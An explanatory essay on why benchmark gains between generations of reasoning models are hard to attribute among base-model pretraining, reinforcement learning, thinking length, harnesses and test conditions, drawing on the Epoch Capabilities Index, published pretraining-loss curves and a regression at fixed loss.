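# Why gains between generations of reasoning models are hard to attribute, and what would make it possible

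## What changes between one reasoning model and the next

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the early examples. OpenAI released the first public reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and its line has since run through o3 and GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Each new release in such a line is a generation. Test scores usually rise from one generation to the next, but it is much harder to explain why, because developers seldom change one thing at a time and publish little about what they changed.

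### How developers make and test a reasoning model

A developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, which for DeepSeek-V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting network is called the base model. Developers measure its quality by its pretraining loss on text held back from training, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next tokens, on average. A base model contains a lot of information, but it is trained to continue text and does not reliably answer questions.

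Many developers then continue next-token training on a narrower set of data, often worked solutions to math and programming problems, in a stage called mid-training. Only the data change, so an outsider can rarely tell where pretraining stopped. This makes later gains harder to attribute, because a model already trained on many worked solutions gives RL an easier start, and part of a gain that seems to come from RL may come from that earlier training.

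In RL training, the model attempts each task many times. A checker marks the attempts, using an answer key for mathematics or automatic tests for code, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on an earlier model, V3. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining took 3.29 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, V3's own later training took 1.2 × 10²³, and the further training that produced R1 took 6.1 × 10²³, or about 15% of the total.

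After training fixes a model's weights, its benchmark score, typically the share of tasks it gets right, can still vary a good deal. The score depends on how much the model thinks before answering, which can range from a few hundred tokens to a hundred thousand. It also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and prompts, keeps its memory, and controls how often it may retry. Test conditions also affect the score, including the version of the question set, the grading and the number of runs.

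Single benchmarks soon become too easy to separate new models, which is why much of the evidence on generations comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They suppose that model *m* scores on benchmark *b* according to

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness with which scores on that benchmark climb, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, gives every model a place on one scale even where two models never took the same test. The public index combines 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between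 models mean anything. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time.

The index does not hold test conditions constant, so a difference in ECI reflects the models together with their harnesses and thinking settings. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the scores Epoch AI collects from external sources generally come from different harnesses for different models. Epoch AI's tables also list GPT-5 at a "high" thinking setting but GPT-5.2 at "xhigh".

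### One gap and several unknowns

Write the score as

S = f(B, R, T, H, C),

with B for the base model (including any mid-training), R for RL training, T for the length of thinking, H for the harness and C for the test conditions. Attribution means saying how much of a gain would have been absent had one factor stayed as it was. For RL training, with 0 marking the old generation and 1 the new, that quantity is

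f(B₁, R₁, T₁, H₁, C₁) − f(B₁, R₀, T₁, H₁, C₁).

The public can observe the first term. The second is the score of a model with the new base and the old RL training, and usually nobody outside the developer has seen such a model, if it exists at all. The public instead has the old release, f(B₀, R₀, T₀, H₀, C₀), in which everything differs. The base model improved at the same time as the RL training changed, so their effects cannot be told apart, and each is a confound for anyone studying the other.

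Suppose the old model scores 50 on a benchmark and the new one scores 70 under identical test conditions. Here are two possible explanations for the 20-point gain.

| Factor | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +14 | +1 |
| RL training | +2 | +10 |
| Thinking length | +3 | +6 |
| Harness | +1 | +3 |
| Total | +20 | +20 |

Accounts A and B both fit the 20-point gain exactly. Without the changes to RL training, the gain would have been 18 points under account A but only 10 under account B. With one equation and four unknowns, infinitely many other accounts fit just as well, including some in which a factor lowered the score. Measuring the total gain more precisely would not help choose between them. Only a different kind of measurement would, such as running the new model in the old harness, which would show the harness's contribution but leave the other three unknown.

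The table also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that contributions add up. For example, a better base alone might bring 4 points, more RL alone 3, and the two together 12, since RL has more to work with in a stronger network. Removing the extra RL would then lose 8 of the 12 points, and removing the better base would lose 9. Both attributions are correct, but they add up to 17 points of a 12-point gain. Anyone who claims that RL "accounts for" some percentage of a gain therefore needs to specify what is assumed to stay fixed.

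GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is a recent example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and also announces an update to Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding and computer work. The amount of thinking fell too. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that in Codex the model used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Training could have added four points with no loss from the shorter thinking, or it could have added seven and the shorter thinking removed three. The two models tied at 61 on Artificial Analysis's own general index, so even the size of the gain depends on the choice of tests.

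### Why more generations do not settle it

The factors that change between releases mostly change together, because developers with growing budgets tend to spend more on everything. This makes it hard to separate their effects with a regression, even with data from more releases. Four gaps between releases would provide enough equations to solve for four unknown effects only if the factors changed independently.

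If the next generation brings half as large a step in every factor, account A above predicts a gain of 7 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 10 points, and account B predicts 0.5 + 5 + 3 + 1.5 = 10 points. A 10-point gain would therefore fit both accounts equally well. More generally, if a generation takes a step of size *g* in all four factors, its gap is *g*(a + b + c + d), where the letters are the four effects. A hundred such generations would give a very precise estimate of the sum but no information about how it divides among the four factors.

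Real factors do not rise exactly together, and the differences in how they rise carry some information. But those differences are small and the scores are noisy. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has a score of 161.7 with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, which is wider than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of training compute and algorithms, which is hard because the two have improved together. They compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the models share a recipe but differ in compute. This gave them the effect of compute alone, and they attributed the remaining progress of frontier models to algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. However, the separate estimates from the three generations were fourfold,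 fivefold and twentyfold, and the uncertainty ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50. Their "algorithms" term also covers everything that compute leaves unexplained, so it combines the effects of RL, longer thinking and better harnesses.

### The speed-up of 2024

The best-known example of the problem is a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The analysts fitted eight candidate curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity. To compare the curves, they fitted each one to the data up to some date and tested its forecast of the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise.

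Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's update of September 2026 estimates that the ECI frontier rises 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The jump between its fitted lines in mid-September 2024 is about 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

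Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more computation at answer time and visible reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so the steeper line does not measure the effect of RL alone. The rule for sorting the models also makes the gains harder to attribute. In the September update, every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) counts as non-reasoning unless it is on a list of seven, and every later model counts as reasoning. For most of the period, the label therefore depends only on release date, and the steeper line reflects everything that improved after the cutoff, including base models and harnesses.

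The date of the break is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two lines joined at a breakpoint to data up to December 2025. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date ended on 19 August 2024, over three weeks before o1-preview came out. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, but their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

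An April break probably does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, even though it predates the first of them. The hinge method fits two lines that must meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump and can only make room for one by moving the hinge earlier. The two lines of the September 2026 update show the size of this effect. When extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A sudden jump in September 2024 and a gradual turn that spring would therefore produce similar results under the hinge method.

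Non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster after mid-2024, which is a better reason to doubt that reasoning models explain all of the acceleration. In Epoch AI's September table, the best non-reasoning score rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. It then rose to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. This comparison uses few models with wide error bars, and June 2024 was chosen as the dividing point with hindsight. Better base models, better data or early RL without long reasoning could each have caused the faster gains.

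WeirdML V2 is the one measure without a speed-up, but it does not clearly separate the causes. It allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such a setting. The test therefore differs from the others in both its lack of tools and its distance from the training tasks, and either could explain the result. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

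Splitting the trend by company makes its cause even harder to identify. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread opened in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Epoch AI's September table is broadly consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Many people attribute the second acceleration to AI agents that help with AI research. Nobody had explained the first that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why the second couldn't simply be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale RL a year later. The curves alone aren't enough to tell whether the two accelerations had the same cause.

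Access to a developer's internal evidence reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Record scores, viewed without such access, are even weaker evidence. When Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the ECI in November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed it above the trend but cautioned that it was a single data point. The September trend line had pointed to about 168 for that week, with a 90% range that reached 174.

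### What depends on the answer

The most immediate practical difference between gains from training and gains from longer thinking is cost. A developer pays for a training gain once, however many people use the model, but longer thinking costs money at every use. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how much they cost to run. At Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, an extra 10,000 thinking tokens add 50 cents to a question, or $500 million over a billion questions.

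Forecasts also depend on which account is right. If account A describes a typical generation, another large increase in RL training will bring little, and progress will depend on better base models. If account B does, RL has produced much of the gain, and future progress depends on how long RL training can keep growing faster than budgets. On Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning stage could grow a little more than fivefold before it cost as much as pretraining. After that, most further growth would have to come from larger budgets, and a trend that relied on rapid RL scaling would probably slow.

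## Changes of base model and comparisons at equal pretraining loss

Account A credits the base model with 14 of the 20 points and account B with only one, so it makes sense to first ask whether the base model changed at all. Outsiders don't know this for most commercial reasoning models, because pretraining is commercially sensitive. When OpenAI released figures on its base models in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

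Product names don't reliably indicate whether two models share a base model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents GPT-5.4 Thinking as the latest model in the GPT-5 series and names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model to compare it with. But in the figures OpenAI released eight months later, pretraining starts to improve again with GPT-5.3, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The two models that the system card compares therefore probably have different base models.

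### Clues to the base model

Outsiders infer a model's base from indirect clues, mainly its knowledge cutoff, tokenizer, price and speed. The case of o3 shows how much they can learn this way. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, two days after GPT-4.1, a model that answers without long reasoning. The earlier o1 was built on GPT-4o, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a late-2024 article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI could have built o3 on GPT-4o too, or on GPT-4.1.

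The knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, is evidence that o3 was built on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. OpenAI's developer documentation gives 1 June 2024 for both o3 and GPT-4.1, and 1 October 2023 for both GPT-4o and o1. However, a developer can also move the cutoff by training an existing network further on newer text. So o3 could be built on GPT-4o with eight more months of text. GPT-4.1 could be too, in which case GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would not be separately pretrained networks.

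A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary fixes the size of the network's first and last layers, which makes it awkward to replace after pretraining. Two models with different tokenizers therefore very likely have different bases. A shared tokenizer is much weaker evidence of a shared base, because a company can use one tokenizer for years of separate pretraining runs. In its documentation for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI describes their tokenizer as an extension of o200k, which it also used for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

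Price is even less reliable for identifying the base model, because it can change while the model stays the same. At launch, o3 cost $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In June 2025 OpenAI cut these prices to $2 and $8, the same as GPT-4.1's. It explained that o3 was still the same model, running on more efficient software.

A model's response speed can reveal something about its network design. Epoch AI measured how the wait for the first token grows with prompt length. The curve bent clearly upwards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol but stayed close to a straight line for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Such a test can separate two families of models, but it cannot detect a new pretraining run that uses the same design with better data. New chips or serving software could also change the curve even if the model stayed the same.

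These clues can sometimes rule out a shared base but seldom confirm one. Even proof that the base had changed would not show how much better the new one was.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss offers a measure of that improvement. For a held-out text of *N* tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all the tokens in the text. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity, and perplexity itself is e raised to that power.

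Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.07. If a better model raises the last probability to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 0.84. The least probable token accounts for most of the original loss and all of the improvement.

Pretraining loss is useful for attribution because it describes only the base model, B in the notation S = f(B, R, T, H, C). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the company's reply to OpenAI, that the loss does not depend on RL, which comes after pretraining. Longer thinking does not affect it either, because the model only has to predict the next token of a fixed text, and no harness is involved.

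But it reduces B to a single number. The case for trusting that number is that a model must find structure in text to predict it well. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, and sees most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. According to the software company Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team reasoned the same way and preferred loss to task benchmarks as its main measure.

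### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published base-model losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. If these losses are averages per token in natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%.

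In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, though 凤凰网 reports METR's range as about four to ten times.

The slope of 0.022 averages two different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by only about 0.01. thezvi sees little difference in loss even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the public ECI,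 and Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, a gain of 29 points.

OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat in 2024, so a lower loss there was not the reason the ECI frontier rose faster that year. This counts against one of the explanations left open earlier, that better base models caused the speed-up, at least for OpenAI and for improvements that show up in loss.

In 2026, by contrast, the loss began to fall several times as fast, while OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI rose by perhaps a fifth. OpenAI gained 8 points in the eight months from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December, or about 12 a year, and 11 points in the nine months from then to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or between 14 and 15 a year. The exact rates mean little, because there are so few models and the "Pro" versions use extra computation on each answer, but ECI gains did not accelerate anywhere near sevenfold.

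Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested an explanation for the gap on 5 December, namely that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss doesn't measure that ability, because the test doesn't require long outputs, but an index built from reasoning-heavy benchmarks can. If so, a model could become much better at prediction without a matching rise in its index score. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its full reports. A simpler possibility is that a fall in loss of 0.05 corresponds to a different number of index points at a loss of 0.80 than at 0.90.

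### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan's reply of 4 December 2026 added Anthropic's loss curve and set both companies' losses beside a capability score from Anthropic's version of the ECI (AECI). According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced the AECI in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. It uses the same statistical approach as the public index but draws on Anthropic's internal benchmarks as well as external ones.

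| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

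Anthropic and OpenAI each measured its models' losses on its own code, so only the trends are comparable across companies, as oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A Claude model with a loss of 0.279 is not three times as good a predictor as GPT-4o. The scores are also hard to compare across companies because, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Comparing models from the same company avoids the problem with losses and reduces the problem with scores.

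GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scores 22 points higher. On the public ECI, GPT-4o scores 128.8 and o3 scores 147.1. The gap is smaller there, at about 18 points, but it shows that the result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, concludes from the 22-point gap that much of the gain came from RL.

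That is probably right, but the comparison supports only a weaker claim, because it holds only the base model's loss roughly constant. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI changed the RL training, the length of thinking and the use of tools, and the 22-point difference includes the effects of all three. RL taught o3 to think at length, so one could fairly credit RL with the benefit of the thinking too. But finding out how o3 would score if it had to answer as briefly as GPT-4o would require a different experiment.

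GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as a large model without long reasoning, allows a second kind of comparison. It has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. Its loss is also lower than o3's, but it scores 12 points below o3. The four results fit into a small grid with one empty cell.

| | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.90 | GPT-4o, 127 | o3, 149 |
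| Loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5, 137 | ? |

The empty cell is the missing counterfactual from the earlier formula, a model with the better base and the RL training of early 2025. If the two effects added up, it would score 127 + 10 + 22 = 159. If RL adds more to a stronger base, it would score higher. No public model fills the cell. GPT-5.5 comes closest, since its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, and its Pro version scored 161.7 on the public ECI. But it came out more than a year after GPT-4.5 and used everything OpenAI had learned about RL in the meantime, so we can't tell from its score whether the effects add up or reinforce each other.

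In the grid, the step to long reasoning added about twice as many points over this period as the step to GPT-4.5's base. The 10 points for the base are approximate, because OpenAI could also have improved its other post-training in the nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

For the three Claude Sonnet models, the loss stayed at 0.279 while the score rose by 10.5 points. The first 2.9 points came before Anthropic released any reasoning model, so not all gains at equal loss come from long reasoning.

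Anthropic's 2026 models are less well known but just as instructive for attribution. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the score rose by 4.8 points. The better base may have contributed little to the second gain, or it may have contributed a lot while RL and the other factors contributed less than they had to the first. Knowing the loss therefore does not settle the choice between accounts A and B.

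Ranking models by loss can fail even within one company's recent work. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4), though measurement error could explain a gap that small. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as the August model and scored 3.6 points higher.

### A regression at fixed loss

It is unclear how typical any single pair of models is. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) uses open-weight models to estimate how quickly scores rise when loss stays the same. Anyone can download these models, often including the base, and measure the loss directly. The study covers every reasoning model with both a public ECI score and an available base, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. These 19 models were released between January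 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters.

The regression has the form

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date).

The coefficient *c* is the yearly gain in points when the base model's loss does not change. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at constant loss is 52% of that rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Pachocki had proposed a cap on loss as one basis for common limits on AI development. Ivanov concludes that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models.

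It is tempting to read the 52% as the contribution of RL. But it covers everything that improved with time and did not lower the base model's loss:

- more RL, and better tasks and rewards for it
- better supervised examples, including solutions written by stronger models
- longer thinking, or better use of the same amount
- harnesses and test settings that improved between one model's evaluation and the next
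- improvements to the base that next-token prediction on Ivanov's texts does not detect

The other 48% also mixes several causes. At any one date, the models with the lowest loss tend to be the largest and to come from the developers with the most money, who can also afford more RL. The regression has no separate term for RL spending, so *b*, the coefficient on loss, probably includes part of its effect. That would make the 52% too low as an estimate of the contribution from outside pretraining. Undetected improvements to the base model have the opposite effect, because the regression counts them under *c*. Ivanov's interval reflects sampling uncertainty and does not cover either bias. A high R² does not rule them out, because an equation can predict scores very well even when its coefficients mix several causes.

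The estimate also leaves out the largest single improvement, the one from ordinary models to reasoning models, which accounts for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the regression measures only improvement among them.

Ivanov doubts that the result transfers to closed models, and OpenAI's results give him some support. Between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the company gained about 12 points a year at nearly constant pretraining loss, well above Ivanov's upper limit of 9.0. That rate comes from only two models, each score is uncertain by a few points, and the "Pro" setting inflates the rate somewhat. Still, it suggests that a company with a large RL budget can improve faster at fixed loss than the open-weight average.

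### How far to trust the loss figures

All of this depends on loss being a fair measure of the base model, which critics have questioned on several grounds, including the choice of test data. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and developers have been putting more code into pretraining. A model could therefore become much better at predicting code without becoming much better in general, in which case the steep fall in loss in 2026 would exaggerate the improvement. Ivanov computed each model's loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly affected the 52%. Code is therefore unlikely to be a misleading test in general. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's test, which used a single company's codebase, because losses on Ivanov's individual datasets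 did not always correlate as strongly as losses on the mixtures.

thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. According to 凤凰网's summary of Kaplan's article, a developer can shift the loss without weakening the final model by changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines at the end of pretraining, by adding a second training objective, or by letting the format of the test data drift away from the training data. Kaplan lists these as ways around a cap, but a change of recipe made for other reasons in early 2026 could also shift the loss and produce such an artefact.

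Anthropic's curve gives only modest support for the acceleration in OpenAI's. 凤凰网 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. Yet the loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (0.279), and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) to Anthropic's best unreleased model in November (0.225). The later rate is only about 2.4 times as fast, even with an unreleased model included, whereas METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its fit. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, since the two companies could have progressed differently, but they don't independently confirm it either.

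Differences between tokenizers also make losses hard to compare. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text a token holds, and O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that two equally capable models with different vocabularies will have different losses. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the larger o200k for GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would hold more text and be harder to predict, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. GPT-4o, which appears no better than GPT-4 on the curve, would then have improved on it by 0.05, almost twice the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

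Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, instead of tokens, makes the result independent of the tokenizer. Ivanov normalised his losses in a similar way. For OpenAI's curve, the objection mainly weakens the claim that pretraining made no progress between 2023 and 2025. It barely affects the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 if the two share a base, because they would then also share a tokenizer.

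Nobody outside OpenAI knows how noisy the losses are. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, a test on 100,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.006, three times the difference between o1 and o3. The difference between two models can be measured somewhat more precisely, because both are tested on the same hard tokens, but the gap between 0.904 and 0.902 could still easily be noise.

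Noise of this size does not change the main result, though. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss 0.028 lower, or 0.0028 per point. At that rate, a better base model would explain the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 only if its loss were about 0.06 lower, but the measured difference is 0.002. Measurement error could account for the discrepancy only if it were about twice the loss gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and an error that large would make the published curve useless for the period before 2026.

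Mid-training is harder to deal with. Loss measured before mid-training leaves out whatever the worked solutions contribute, while loss measured afterwards includes their contribution only so far as they help the model predict the test text. Thousands of worked proofs could prepare a model very well for RL but barely improve its predictions of OpenAI's code, so two models with equal loss can be unequal starting points for RL. Kaplan adds that under a cap on pretraining loss, a developer could move next-token prediction into the RL stage. Ivanov's regression has the same problem, because published base models may already include different amounts of mid-training. Reporting loss both before and after mid-training would help, as would measuring it on several kinds of text.

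### Whether equal loss means the same base

Even if o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss, they may have different base models. Suppose a text has two tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 while another gives them 0.6 and 0.3. Both products are 0.18, so both models have a loss of 0.86 per token, although each predicts a different token better. Among real models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o have published losses that differ by less than 0.01, but their tokenizers differ, so their base models were almost certainly pretrained separately.

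A clear difference in loss is more informative, since one network tested twice on the same text should give the same result. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 therefore makes it very unlikely to share a base with GPT-4o. The public evidence does not settle the question about o3. A loss of 0.902 fits GPT-4o with some further training on newer text, which would also explain the later knowledge cutoff, but it fits a new network of about the same quality equally well. GPT-4.1 could be either. The distinction matters less for attribution, because whichever network OpenAI used was hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting code. If o3 owes much of its 22 points to a better base, the improvement must be of a kind that loss on code does not detect, most likely from mid-training on worked solutions.

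## How much reinforcement learning was added, and on what data

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at nearly the same pretraining loss, which makes RL the obvious candidate for much of the gain. But "more RL" can mean more compute spent on the RL stage, more or better training tasks, or a better method for turning the model's successes and failures into changes to its weights. Forecasts depend on which of these changed, because a developer has to pay for compute again with every new model and good tasks take time to write and check, while a better method costs little to reuse.

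Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a formula that helps to keep these apart. They describe the share of problems that a model solves after an amount *C* of RL compute as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The formula applies to one base model and one set of training tasks. More compute moves a model along its curve, while a better method gives it a new curve with a higher ceiling or a faster climb. New tasks also change the curve and can change which problems the model is good at.

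Suppose a model starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 52%, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). After 10,000 GPU-hours it solves 41% of the problems, and the next release solves 45.5%. The developer could have kept the old method and trained for 23,800 GPU-hours, trained for 10,000 again with a better method that raised the ceiling to 61%, or kept the same method and compute but trained on tasks closer to the test. The published scores would be the same in all three cases, so an outsider who doesn't know the compute, method or tasks cannot tell which change produced the gain.

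### Estimates of RL compute

The best-known public figure is that OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1. It comes from a chart, shown in the livestream that announced o3, that plots scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, against training compute. The presenters did not explain what the compute included. Epoch AI concludes that it was almost certainly the compute for RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that were its total training compute. This inference is convincing but not certain, because the chart's compute axis is ambiguous.

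The ratio also says nothing about the absolute amounts. For those, Epoch AI turned to reasoning models whose developers had published more.

| Model | RL compute (operations) | Share of the base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

Each estimate depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Microsoft reported 90 training steps for Phi-4-reasoning, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each. Epoch AI assumed a typical attempt was 10,000 tokens long, based on the visual midpoint of a graph, which gives a total of 460 million tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training the model's 14 billion parameters would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Nvidia published chip-hours for Nemotron,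 so Epoch AI had to guess how fast the chips ran, and assumed 30% of their top speed.

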